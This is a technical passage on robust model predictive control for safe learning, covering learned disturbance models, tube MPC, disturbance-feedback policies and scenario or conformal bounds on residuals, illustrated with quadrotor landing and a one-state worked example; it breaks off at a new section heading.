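# Robust model predictive control for safe learning: learned disturbance models and the cost of computation

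## Model predictive control, disturbances and safe learning

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, measures the system's new state and plans again. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s, and engineers now apply it to cars, robots and drones. Its main attraction is that it directly accounts for limits, such as how far a valve can open or the edges of a car's lane, before the system reaches them. Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, call it the prime methodology for constrained control.

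However, the quality of a plan depends on the accuracy of the model. Robust MPC handles model error by accepting only plans that respect the limits for every error within a stated bound. A careful engineer who has to guess this bound will choose a large one, which makes the controller more cautious. Safe learning methods use measurements to estimate the bound, or the missing part of the model itself, so that the controller can become less cautious without becoming unsafe.

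### The planning loop

Take a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, coming in to land. Its *state* x is the list of numbers that sums up its present condition: position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. For vertical motion alone two numbers are enough, the height h and the vertical speed v. The *input* u is whatever the controller can set, here the thrust divided by the drone's mass. The *dynamics* f are the rule that turns the present state and input into the state one time step later. With a step of Δ seconds,

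h⁺ = h + Δ·v
v⁺ = v + Δ·(u − 9.81)

where the plus sign marks the value at the next step and 9.81 is the pull of gravity in metres per second squared. *Constraints* are the limits on state and input. The drone must not sink into the ground or into a table that it is crossing, and its motors have a greatest thrust. The usual symbols are X for the set of allowed states and U for the set of allowed inputs.

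The controller predicts the system's state over the next N steps, where N is the *horizon*. It searches for the inputs that make a *cost* as small as possible while keeping every predicted state in X and every input in U. The cost typically adds up squared distances from the target and squared inputs, with weights that the engineer sets. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) explains that a heavy weight on the state brings the system to its target faster, and a heavy weight on the input keeps the inputs small. The controller applies only the first input, discards the rest, measures the new state and solves the problem again. At twenty steps a second, it has 50 milliseconds for each round.

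### What the model leaves out

The two equations above are wrong close to the ground. A rotor is more efficient there because the ground confines its downwash. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists this ground effect and wind as the two main aerodynamic disturbances on a quadrotor. A standard formula multiplies the thrust of a single rotor of diameter D at height z by 1/(1 − (D/8z)²), which adds 1.6 percent at a height of one diameter and 6.7 percent at half a diameter. The formula assumes steady airflow, but the airflow around a landing drone is unsteady. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) landed a 1.5-kilogram quadrotor with a controller that ignored ground effect, and it finished with a height error of 13 centimetres.

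Engineers write the true dynamics as

x⁺ = f(x, u) + w

where w, the *disturbance*, is the difference between the state that arrives and the state that the model predicted. Some of it comes from outside, such as a gust, and would be different if the drone flew the same path again. The rest is model error. Ground effect belongs here: it depends on height and thrust, and it comes back whenever the drone returns to the same height with the same thrust. Richards (2023), in *Robust and adaptive MPC*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, splits w accordingly into an unknown function g(x, u), which data can reveal, and a remainder of noise.

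When checking constraints, the planner can ignore the split. It needs only a *disturbance set* W that contains w at every step, and such a set exists if the noise is bounded and g is bounded over the allowed states and inputs. The bound on g holds only while the drone obeys its constraints, and the drone obeys its constraints because of the bound. This isn't circular, because the argument proceeds one step at a time. The drone starts inside the constraints, so the bound covers the next step and the drone is still inside them afterwards, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also uses a disturbance set for a model with errors in its coefficients, combining the effect of those errors and the outside noise into a single, larger set.

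Bounding the disturbance w by a set W is convenient but makes plans conservative, because a planner that knows only W must allow for w taking any value in the set at any moment. For example, when a drone hovers half a rotor diameter above the ground, ground effect adds about 0.65 metres per second squared of upward acceleration that the model omits. An engineer who knows the size of this effect, but not its direction or where it occurs, must allow for that much acceleration up or down, at every height, for the whole horizon. Over one second without correction, this acceleration would move the drone 33 centimetres. A plan to cross a table would therefore have to stay 33 centimetres above it, even though ground effect does not push the drone down. If the engineer can learn the effect to within a tenth of its size, the margin falls to about 3 centimetres. Correction in flight reduces both margins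 but does not change the ratio between them.

In an experiment in *Real-time Neural-MPC* (2022), a quadrotor flew repeatedly over a table with about 2 centimetres to spare. Giving the learned model a map of the surface below cut the vertical tracking error near the table by 72 percent. Shi and colleagues calculated the force missing from their simple model by subtracting gravity and the model's predicted thrust from mass times measured acceleration. A neural network trained on that force reduced the landing error from 13 centimetres to zero.

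Learned models can also make control less accurate. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares the Neural Lander method with PID, a standard industrial controller that makes no predictions. Compared with PID, Neural Lander reduced the landing error from 2.20 to 0.57 metres but increased the take-off error from 0.13 to 0.24 metres. The learned model's remaining error is also a disturbance and needs its own bound.

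### The robust planning problem

Robust MPC writes the disturbance set into the plan. From the current state x, it solves:

choose policies π₀, …, π_N₋₁
to minimise ℓ(x̄₀, ū₀) + … + ℓ(x̄_N₋₁, ū_N₋₁) + V(x̄_N)
so that, for every sequence w₀, …, w_N₋₁ in W,
x₀ = x, u_k = π_k(x_k), x_k₊₁ = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k,
x_k ∈ X, u_k ∈ U and x_N ∈ X_f.

Here ℓ is the cost of one step and V is the cost of the plan's final state. Bars mark the *nominal trajectory*, the path the model predicts without the disturbance. The cost is computed only on this path, but the constraints must hold on every path that W permits. X_f is the terminal set, discussed below.

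The controller optimises over policies, which are rules that map a future state to an input. Policies let later inputs respond to earlier disturbances, which a plan of fixed inputs cannot do. Richards points out that optimising over all possible policies is intractable, so practical methods restrict them to a simple family. Many then surround the nominal trajectory with a *tube*, a set of possible deviations, and tighten the constraints by its width.

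### A car that can always stop

A system that obeys its constraints now may be unable to obey them later. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If the car is 30 metres from a wall, no controller can stop it in time, even though it has not yet violated a constraint.

A state is safe if the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance. Braking from any safe state leads to another safe state, so the set of safe states is *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the system inside it. In a *robust invariant set*, a known controller keeps the system inside under every disturbance in W. If a wet road may reduce the car's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and the safe set shrinks.

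MPC looks only N steps ahead, so a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end one step before a crash. Each plan must therefore end in a *terminal set* that is invariant. For the car, the simplest choice is standstill, so every plan must finish with the car stopped. This ensures *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Fink gives a proof for linear systems that constructs the next plan from the old one by dropping the input just applied, keeping the others, and adding a final input that holds the state in the terminal set. For the car, that means following the rest of the old plan and then staying parked. This plan may not be the best available, but it satisfies every constraint.

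The proof assumes that the car is exactly where the old plan predicted. A disturbance moves the car off that position, and the reused plan may then overshoot a limit by a few centimetres. Robust MPC must therefore include a margin for this deviation in the original plan, and its terminal set must be robustly invariant.

Standstill is an easy terminal set to find, but a restrictive one. With a horizon of three seconds, the car above can plan a full stop only from 15 metres per second or less, even on an empty road. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) explains that using resting states can drastically reduce the region in which the controller works, but that larger invariant sets are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) makes the same point and describes a common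 fallback, which is to let the plan miss the terminal set but penalize this heavily in the objective, in the hope that a later plan will reach it. This makes the current problem solvable again but gives up the guarantee.

### Linear and nonlinear dynamics

The vertical drone model is *linear* when u is measured relative to the thrust that balances gravity. The next state is then a weighted sum of the present state and input, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, with fixed matrices A and B. The model becomes *nonlinear* when the drone tilts, because sideways acceleration is the thrust multiplied by the sine of the tilt. Ground effect is also nonlinear, because its formula has the height squared in a denominator.

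With a linear model, every predicted state is a linear function of the planned inputs. If the cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear inequalities, planning becomes a *quadratic program*, the problem of minimising a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities. With four motors and twenty steps, the program has 80 variables. If no weight in the cost is negative, the quadratic function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard software solves the program quickly and reliably. Nonlinear dynamics generally give a nonconvex problem, as Schoellig and colleagues note. A solver may then stop at a local minimum that is not global, or fail to find a safe plan even when one exists.

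Robustness widens the gap in computation between linear and nonlinear systems. In a linear system, the deviation from the plan grows in the same way whatever the plan, so engineers can compute the worst case before the flight. In a nonlinear system, the deviation depends on the path, which the optimiser is still choosing.

### Learning while the constraints hold

*Safe learning* means collecting data from a system and improving its controller without violating the constraints, either during learning or afterwards. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, stress safety during learning because failures in that period destroy hardware. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, starts with random actions, and a few of these can crash a drone flying near the ground.

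By this definition, Neural Lander is not safe learning, although it learns and comes with a proof. An expert pilot flew the drone to gather the data, and the network was trained afterwards. The proof shows that the tracking error shrinks to a size proportional to the network's largest error, but it assumes a bound on that error and doesn't cover state constraints. In tests without a limit on how sharply the network's output could change, the controller could crash the drone.

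A safe learning controller begins with a set W large enough to be trusted to contain the true disturbance. It acts cautiously, records the prediction error x⁺ − f(x, u) at each step, and uses these records to shrink W or correct f. Data alone cannot justify either change. For example, measurements of the error at ten heights do not bound the error at an eleventh unless something limits how fast the error can vary with height. Brunke and colleagues argue more generally that safety guarantees come from the assumptions built into the problem.

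### How much a guarantee promises

A robust guarantee is the strictest kind. It ensures that the state stays in X at every step for every disturbance in W. It is not probabilistic and can hold indefinitely, but it no longer applies if W is too small to contain all the disturbances that actually occur.

Some noise has no bound, the Gaussian bell curve being the usual example, and then the promise has to be probabilistic. It can cover the whole run of T steps,

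P(x_k ∈ X for all k ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of any violation at all. Or it can cover each step by itself,

P(x_k ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ for each k ≤ T.

A safety guarantee for each step is much weaker than one with the same probability for a whole flight, though the formulas look alike. A one-minute flight at twenty steps a second has 1,200 steps, so 99 percent safety at each step permits twelve violations on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of a flight with no violations could be as low as six in a million. Violations tend to cluster, so the true chance is usually higher, but the per-step guarantee doesn't determine how much higher. To guarantee 99 percent safety for the whole flight by adding up the per-step risks, an engineer would have to limit the risk at each step to one in 120,000.

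Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, criticize many earlier methods for stopping at the per-step form. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a method for planning robot motion, also favors the whole-run form because risk accumulates over time. The per-step form is still used because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe at every step of an endless run is zero, as *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) explains. Learned bounds can avoid this problem if the remaining noise is bounded. The risk then comes from the data used to learn the bound, and the system takes that risk only once. With probability 1 − δ the bound is correct, in which case the constraints hold for as long as the system runs.

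### Less caution, more computation

Schoellig and colleagues give a small example of how additional data can improve performance under a safety margin. A simulated car crossed hilly ground under a speed limit, learning the terrain with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. With no safety margin, the car broke the limit. A margin of two standard deviations eliminated the observed violations but increased the value of the cost function. Adding measurements from a stretch the data had missed lowered that value at the same margin, still without violations.

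Using a learned disturbance model takes more computing time, because the planner has to carry the uncertainty forward through every step of the horizon while it is still choosing the path. Brunke and colleagues explain that Gaussian uncertainty stops being Gaussian after one step through nonlinear dynamics, so methods approximate it, and that many approximate further to run in real time, for instance by holding the uncertainty fixed over the whole horizon. Those shortcuts can invalidate the probabilistic guarantee that the model was meant to support. A good disturbance model makes a controller less cautious, but a drone with 50 milliseconds to compute each plan may not have time to use the model rigorously.

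## How a bound on the disturbance becomes a safe action

The robust planning problem requires the constraints to hold on each of the infinitely many paths that W permits. For a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, tube MPC replaces these paths with one nominal path and tighter constraints. An engineer works out the tighter constraints once, before the controller runs, so the controller only has to solve an ordinary quadratic program at each time step.

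### The plan and the deviation from it

The planner chooses nominal inputs ū₀, ū₁, … and with them a nominal trajectory that obeys x̄⁺ = Ax̄ + Bū. Disturbances push the real state off this trajectory, so the plan includes a correction proportional to the deviation e = x − x̄:

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

The matrix K is the *feedback gain*, which the engineer fixes in advance. Subtracting the nominal dynamics from the real ones gives

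e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

The nominal plan cancels out of this equation, so the engineer can compute the worst case beforehand. The engineer must choose K so that A + BK is *stable*, meaning that repeatedly multiplying any deviation by A + BK shrinks it toward zero.

If the plan starts at the measured state, the deviation starts at zero. It is w₀ after one step and (A + BK)w₀ + w₁ after two. Old disturbances fade while new ones arrive. Bounding the total means adding sets, and the *Minkowski sum* ⊕ does this: it contains every result of adding a member of one set to a member of the other. After i steps the deviation lies in

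R_i = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)ⁱ⁻¹W,

and the tube is the sequence of sets x̄_i ⊕ R_i.

The *Pontryagin difference* ⊖ tightens the constraints. The set X ⊖ R_i contains the points that stay in X whichever member of R_i is added to them, so if x̄_i lies in X ⊖ R_i, the real state lies in X. The correction Ke also uses part of the input, so ū_i must lie in U ⊖ KR_i. Richards shows that if the sets have flat faces, computing the difference takes one linear program per face. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) note in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* that the difference can be empty, in which case no plan exists.

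### A system with one state

Suppose a system follows x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. Without control, a deviation from zero grows by a tenth at every step. With K = −0.6, A + BK is 0.5, so the deviation halves at every step. For intervals centred on zero, the Minkowski sum adds the half-widths and the Pontryagin difference subtracts them. The tube's half-width is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it tends to 0.2. A nominal state within 0.8 of zero is therefore safe at any step. The correction can use up to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the input, which leaves 0.88 for the nominal input.

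If the plan contains no feedback, the radius after n steps is 1.1ⁿ − 1. It reaches 0.95 at step 7 and 1.14 at step 8, where the tube is wider than the allowed interval. No plan of eight or more steps is feasible, not even one that starts at zero and is meant to stay there. The real system would not drift this far, because the controller measures the state and plans again at every step. Including K in the plan accounts for these later corrections, which a plan of fixed inputs leaves out.

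The radius is proportional to the bound on w. A guessed bound of |w| ≤ 0.5 gives a radius of 1, which leaves the nominal state no room in a long plan. If data reduce the bound from 0.1 to 0.04, the radius tends to 0.08, and the limits rise to 0.92 for the state and 0.952 for the input.

In larger systems the limiting set R_∞ is usually too difficult to compute exactly. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) describes a way to avoid computing it. If a disturbance's effect on both state and input shrinks to at most a fraction α of its original size after N steps, dividing the margin for N steps by 1 − α gives a margin that covers all later steps too. In the example, three steps give a radius of 0.175 and α = 0.5³ = 0.125, so the radius that covers all steps is 0.175/0.875 = 0.2.

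### What the controller solves at each step

Given the measured state x, the planner solves:

choose ū₀, …, ū_N₋₁
to minimise ℓ(x̄₀, ū₀) + … + ℓ(x̄_N₋₁, ū_N₋₁) + V(x̄_N)
so that x̄₀ = x, x̄_i₊₁ = Ax̄_i + Bū_i,
x̄_i ∈ X ⊖ R_i, ū_i ∈ U ⊖ KR_i and x̄_N ∈ X_f ⊖ R_N.

The state constraints apply from i = 1, since the planner cannot change the present state. The terminal set X_f must be robustly invariant under the feedback u = Kx, and that feedback must respect the original limits throughout the set. In the example, the interval from −1 to 1 meets both conditions. From any state in it, the feedback uses at most 0.6 of the input and leads to a state within 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the origin.

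The controller applies ū₀. Because x̄₀ equals x, the correction K(x − x̄₀) is zero, so K affects the action only through the limits.

This version, with limits that tighten along the horizon, goes back to Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*. Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues (2004), in *Robust model predictive control using tubes*, designed controllers that steer a linear system into a terminal set in a given number of steps and keep its state inside a tube for all allowed disturbances. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, then made the nominal starting point x̄₀ a decision variable. Their tube has the constant cross-section R_∞, x must lie in x̄₀ ⊕ R_∞, and the controller applies ū₀ + K(x − x̄₀).

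Suppose the example system is at 0.95. With a constant radius of 0.2, the nominal trajectory may start anywhere from 0.75 to 0.8. If it starts at 0.8, the correction is −0.6 × 0.15 = −0.09. Rawlings and colleagues prefer a free starting point because it can bring the nominal trajectory to its target faster. They also point out that a constant cross-section is needlessly cautious early in the plan. In the example, it limits the nominal state to 0.8 from the start, while the growing tube permits 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 at the first three steps.

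### Why the next plan always exists

Reusing the old plan proves recursive feasibility only if no disturbance moves the system off that plan. Tightening the constraints extends the proof to bounded disturbances. Aswani and colleagues give the full proof, following Chisci and colleagues, and the example shows how it works.

Suppose the horizon is three steps, the state is 0.8, and the cost function is lower at higher states, so that the nominal trajectory sits at its limits of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. The inputs that produce it are 0.02, −0.14 and −0.11, and the controller applies the first. The worst possible disturbance, 0.1, then takes the system to 1.0 instead of 0.9. The state is now exactly on its limit, and we must check whether a safe plan exists from there.

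If the new plan repeated the old inputs, the next one, −0.14, would lead to a nominal state of 0.96, which exceeds the limit of 0.9 for the first step of a plan. But the old plan also contained a feedback rule that corrects for the deviation of 0.1. The rule adds −0.06 to the first input, after which the deviation shrinks to 0.05, and −0.03 to the second, after which it shrinks to 0.025. The corrected inputs, −0.20 and −0.14, lead to nominal states of 0.9 and 0.85, which are exactly the limits for the first and second steps of the new plan.

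The match is no accident. The old plan's second state has become the new plan's first, so its limit has loosened from 0.85 to 0.9. That difference of 0.05 is the largest deviation the first disturbance can have left behind by then. For any linear system,

R_i₊₁ = R_i ⊕ (A + BK)ⁱW,

and the last term is precisely the set of deviations that w₀ can cause i + 1 steps after the old plan began. Each state in the shifted plan moves one step closer to the present, which releases this part of the margin, and the disturbance that has just occurred uses up no more than that. The inputs work the same way: their limits in the example are 1, 0.94 and 0.91, and each loosens by enough to cover the correction.

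The shifted plan is still one input short. In the proof, the missing input comes from the terminal controller u = Kx. From the state 0.85, this gives an input of −0.51 and a final state of 0.425, which is within the limit of 0.825. In general, let y be the last state before this added step; y plus any deviation in R_N₋₁ lies in X_f. Because X_f is robustly invariant, applying the feedback to all these states and adding any new disturbance keeps them in X_f. The resulting states form the set (A + BK)y ⊕ R_N, so the new final state (A + BK)y lies in X_f ⊖ R_N, as the planning problem requires.

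A feasible plan therefore exists at the next step, and by the same argument at every later one. The optimiser may instead choose a plan with a lower objective value. If data shrink W while the controller is running, every limit in this version loosens or stays the same, so the shifted plan remains feasible.

If the disturbance in the example had been 0.12, which is outside W, the state would have reached 1.02 and immediately exceeded its limit. Rawlings and colleagues note that a real plant may need fault detection and a recovery procedure for such cases.

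### Four classes of policy

A fixed gain K is only one way to let later inputs respond to earlier disturbances. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) treats one scheme as never more conservative than another if it can represent every tube and feedback law that the other can. By this measure, disturbance feedback is never more conservative than open-loop inputs or a fixed-gain tube, and optimisation over all policies is never more conservative than disturbance feedback. Open-loop inputs and fixed-gain tubes cannot be ranked this way, because a tube with a nonzero gain cannot represent a plan of fixed inputs. The table gives the tube radius that each class can achieve in the example.

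| Policy | Form | What the planner chooses | Radius in a long plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop inputs | u_k = v_k | the inputs v_k | grows without limit |
| Fixed-gain tube | u_k = ū_k + K(x_k − x̄_k) | the nominal inputs ū_k | 0.2 with K = −0.6 |
| Disturbance feedback | u_k = v_k + Σ Φ_k,j w_j, summed over j < k | the inputs v_k and the matrices Φ_k,j | 0.1 |
| Min-max optimisation | u_k = π_k(x₀, …, x_k) | any functions π_k of the states so far | 0.1 |

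Moving from open-loop inputs to a fixed gain reduces caution most in an unstable system, because it turns a tube that grows without limit into one of bounded width. The benefit is large even in a system that is not strictly unstable. Rawlings and colleagues work through the example x⁺ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 1. After three steps, the two extreme trajectories are 6 apart without feedback and 3.4 apart with feedback designed for the undisturbed system. Over N steps, the gap grows to 2N without feedback but approaches only 3.24 with it.

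How much a fixed-gain tube tightens the limits depends on its gain, and −0.6 is not the best choice for the example. K = −1.1 cancels each deviation in a single step, which cuts the radius to 0.1 and gives limits of 0.9 for the state and 0.89 for the input. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, use a linear program to design the feedback before the controller runs. The program minimises a weighted sum of the shares of the state and input ranges that the tube takes up.

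Often no single gain suits every plan. If the 1.1 in the example were 0.9, deviations would die out by themselves. With K = 0 the correction would then need no input but the radius would tend to 1, whereas with K = −0.9 the radius would be only 0.1 but the correction would take up to 0.09 of the input. The better choice depends on whether the plan runs close to a state limit or an input limit. The engineer does not know this in advance, and it may change within one plan. Disturbance feedback lets the planner postpone corrections while the plan uses the full input and make them afterwards.

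The shape of the tube also affects whether the planner can find a solution. *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis* (2019) tests tubes with a shape fixed in advance on a double integrator, a simple model of a mass pushed by a force. With one shape, the planning problem became infeasible for horizons longer than seven steps, while with another it remained feasible for long horizons. Some tube methods therefore let the planner adjust the cross-section. *Homothetic* tubes scale it up or down at each step, and *elastic* tubes move its faces separately. These refinements help, but *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) argues that computing the feedback offline unavoidably makes the controller conservative, and optimises the feedback online instead.

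### From feedback gains to disturbance responses

The obvious way to optimise feedback online is to let the planner choose a gain for each step. This makes the problem nonconvex, even for a linear system. Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, show why with the system x⁺ = x + u + w, starting at zero with |w| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 3. Let the first input be zero, and let the next two be a gain times the current state, u₁ = L₁x₁ and u₂ = L₂x₂. Since x₁ is w₀ and x₂ is (1 + L₁)w₀ + w₁, the inputs are

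u₁ = L₁w₀
u₂ = L₂(1 + L₁)w₀ + L₂w₁.

The later gain L₂ acts on a state that the earlier gain L₁ has already changed, so u₂ depends on their product. This makes the set of gains that respect the input limit non-convex, meaning that the average of two permitted pairs may not be permitted. For example, the pair L₁ = −1 and L₂ = 3 gives u₂ = 3w₁, and the pair L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 1 gives u₂ = 2w₀ + w₁. Both respect the limit. The average of the two pairs, L₁ = 0 and L₂ = 2, gives u₂ = 2w₀ + 2w₁, which can reach 4 and exceed the limit.

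Disturbance feedback expresses the same inputs in terms of past disturbances. The controller can compute each of these from the measured states and the input it applied, as w_j = x_{j+1} − Ax_j − Bu_j. In the two permitted policies, the coefficients of w₀ and w₁ in u₂ are (0, 3) and (2, 1). Their average is (1, 2), which gives u₂ = w₀ + 2w₁, and this never exceeds 3. Averaging the coefficients of two policies also averages their inputs and states, so the average of two safe policies is always safe.

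The averaged policy can also be written as state feedback, but it then depends on past states as well as the current one. With u₁ = 0, for example, its last input is 2x₂ − x₁. Goulart and Kerrigan prove that every disturbance feedback policy corresponds to a policy that is linear, apart from a constant term, in the current and past states, and vice versa. Corresponding policies produce identical inputs and trajectories, so the convex disturbance feedback form excludes none of these state feedback policies. It includes open-loop inputs, with every Φ_k,j set to zero, and fixed-gain tubes, with Φ_k,j = K(A + BK)ᵏ⁻¹⁻ʲ.

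*System level synthesis* (SLS) takes this idea one step further. Its decision variables are the *closed-loop responses*, which describe how each disturbance changes every later input and state once the feedback has acted. If Φ_k,j is the response of input k to disturbance j and Ψ_k,j is the response of state k, then

Ψ_j₊₁,j = I, and Ψ_k₊₁,j = AΨ_k,j + BΦ_k,j,

where I is the identity matrix. These equations are linear in the unknowns, so they keep the problem convex. The planner chooses responses that satisfy them and can recover the gains afterwards.

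In the original example with K = −0.6, a disturbance of 1 changes the next three states by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the corresponding inputs by −0.6, −0.3 and −0.15. The tube radius after three steps is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute state responses, or 0.175 as before. The planner can now change these responses, so the tightening is part of the optimisation. If it makes the first input response −1.1, the later state responses become zero and the radius falls to 0.1.

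*Fast System Level Synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) states the corresponding result for disturbances confined to a ball. The tightened constraints hold if and only if the original constraints hold for every allowed disturbance, so the tightening adds no caution beyond what the policy class imposes. *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger, 2021) proves that SLS and disturbance feedback reach the same trajectories from the same starting states, including when A and B change over time in a known way. The argument needs linear dynamics, because averaging two sets of inputs in a nonlinear system does not generally average the resulting states, and convexity is lost again.

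Disturbance feedback needs far more variables than a fixed-gain tube because it has a separate matrix for each pair of a disturbance and a later input. Sieber and colleagues propose a compromise in which the response depends only on how long ago the disturbance occurred. The planner still chooses the feedback online, but it must correct disturbances early and late in the plan in the same way.

### Optimising over all policies

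The most general approach, *min-max*, places no restriction on the functions π_k and minimises the cost under the worst disturbance sequence. Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards from the terminal set. It finds every state from which some allowed input leads into that set whatever the disturbance, then repeats the calculation with the new set, for N steps in total. The final set contains every state from which some policy can guarantee safety over the horizon and reach the terminal set. Rawlings and colleagues explain that this approach is rarely practical, because specifying an arbitrary function can take infinitely many numbers.

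With disturbance feedback, doubling the disturbance always doubles the correction. A general policy can respond nonlinearly, for example by ignoring small deviations and saving the input for large ones. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* notes that linear feedback is generally suboptimal for this kind of problem, but that many robust schemes use it anyway to keep the computation tractable.

In the example there is no loss in the tube radius. While the bound on w is 0.1, no policy can reduce the radius below 0.1, because the latest disturbance always arrives after the latest input. The limit on the nominal state can therefore be at most 0.9. If the bound is reduced to 0.04, even the mediocre gain K = −0.6 allows a limit of 0.92, and the best policy allows 0.96.

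## Learning a bounded disturbance set from data

An engineer can use data to tighten the bound on w in two ways. One is to record the model's prediction errors and fit a set around them, which works only if future errors resemble past ones. The other is *set-membership estimation*, which assumes a bound on the outside noise and rules out every model that the data contradict. It works only if the noise stays within the assumed bound.

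### Fitting a set to past prediction errors

Every measured transition yields a *residual*, x⁺ − f(x, u), which is the disturbance at that step. The simplest disturbance set is a box that spans the residuals in each coordinate, from smallest to largest. An ellipsoid can also represent correlations between coordinates, as when gusts that push a drone sideways also tilt it. A polytope, a set with flat faces, can fit the data in as many directions as it has faces.

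*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a polytope that is certainly large enough. A linear program then moves each face inward as far as the residuals allow. The earlier *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) shifts the whole polytope and scales it by a single factor, which leaves it larger than necessary in some directions.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that follows another at a specified distance. The leader's acceleration is unknown to the follower, so it counts as a disturbance. From two starting states, a standard tube controller with the original polytope had no feasible plan, while the controller with the learned set met its constraints. The learned-set controller took 0.24 seconds per step on average, compared with 0.03 for the standard controller, and most of that time went to finding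 the worst case over the learned set.

### How often a new disturbance falls outside the set

A set that contains all past residuals may not contain the next one. The simplest way to estimate this risk is to assume that the residuals are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Among 99 recorded residuals and the next one, each has the same chance of being the largest in size, so the next residual exceeds all the recorded ones with probability at most 1/100. This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

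This guarantee covers only a single step. If the bound stays at the largest of the 99 residuals, on average about 10 of the next 1,000 residuals will exceed it. The chance that none will is about 9 percent, because the largest of all 1,099 residuals would have to be among the first 99. Raising that chance to 99 percent takes 99,000 residuals, which at twenty steps a second is about 82 minutes of data to cover the next 50 seconds.

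More complicated sets need more data. A box for a system with two states has four faces, and the next residual may fall beyond any of them, so with 99 residuals the probability that it falls outside the box can reach 4 percent.

The figure of 1/100 is also an average over all the data sets that the engineer might have collected. With independent residuals, about one data set in twenty gives a bound that later residuals exceed more than 3 percent of the time. *Scenario methods* therefore use two numbers: with confidence 1 − δ in the data set, a new residual falls outside the set with probability at most ε. For a single bound on size, 299 independent residuals are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. For a polytope with m faces in n dimensions, Gao and colleagues use the condition

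N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (n + m + ln(1/δ)),

where N is the number of residuals and e is about 2.718. In their example, with δ = 0.05, 100 residuals gave ε = 0.174 and 10,000 gave ε = 0.0017.

The learned set can only grow while the controller runs, because each new set must contain the previous one and the latest residual. Growth tightens the constraints, so the shifted old plan may no longer be feasible. The guarantee is therefore weaker than ordinary recursive feasibility. With confidence 1 − δ, a feasible planning problem remains feasible at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Even with 10,000 residuals, multiplying this lower bound over 1,000 steps gives less than 20 percent. In simulation, however, no step was infeasible in 100 runs at each of three sample sizes. If the learned set already contains every possible disturbance, a feasible problem stays feasible at every later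 step.

### When past errors stop being representative

Gao and colleagues assume that A and B are known exactly and that the disturbance is purely external noise with a fixed distribution, so the controller's behaviour has no effect on it. Model error, however, depends on the state and input, which are determined in part by feedback.

Suppose the one-state system follows x⁺ = 1.15x + u, while the model uses a coefficient of 1.1 and there is no noise. The residual is then 0.05x. Data collected within 0.2 of zero suggest a bound of 0.01. A bound this small lets the planner allow states close to the limit of 1, but at 0.95 the residual is 0.0475, almost five times the bound. Using the learned bound has taken the system outside the conditions in which the bound was valid. A heavier payload or stronger wind can also make the bound invalid, even if the controller does not change.

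Successive steps of a single flight also tend to resemble each other, since a gust usually lasts longer than one step. An engineer can therefore treat a whole flight as one sample. If 100 flights are independent and share the same conditions and controller, the largest residual of the last flight exceeds every residual of the first 99 with probability at most 1/100. This bound covers the entire flight, but each flight contributes only one number, and a new controller requires new flights. Scenario methods can likewise sample whole trajectories of deviations from a plan. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* cites 2020 work by Hewing and Zeilinger that constructs probabilistic reachable sets this way before the controller runs.

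*Conformal prediction* generalizes the ranking argument. For example, to limit misses to 5 percent, it sets the bound at the 95th smallest of 99 residuals. Some versions handle changed conditions by giving more weight to past residuals from situations like the present one, but this requires knowing how much more or less likely each situation has become. Adaptive versions widen the bound after a miss and narrow it slightly after each success, so the long-run share of misses approaches a chosen value even if the residuals are not exchangeable. However, a low miss rate over an hour does not guarantee that the bound will hold during a particular landing, and widening the bound in flight can leave the planner without a feasible plan.

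### Assuming a family of distributions

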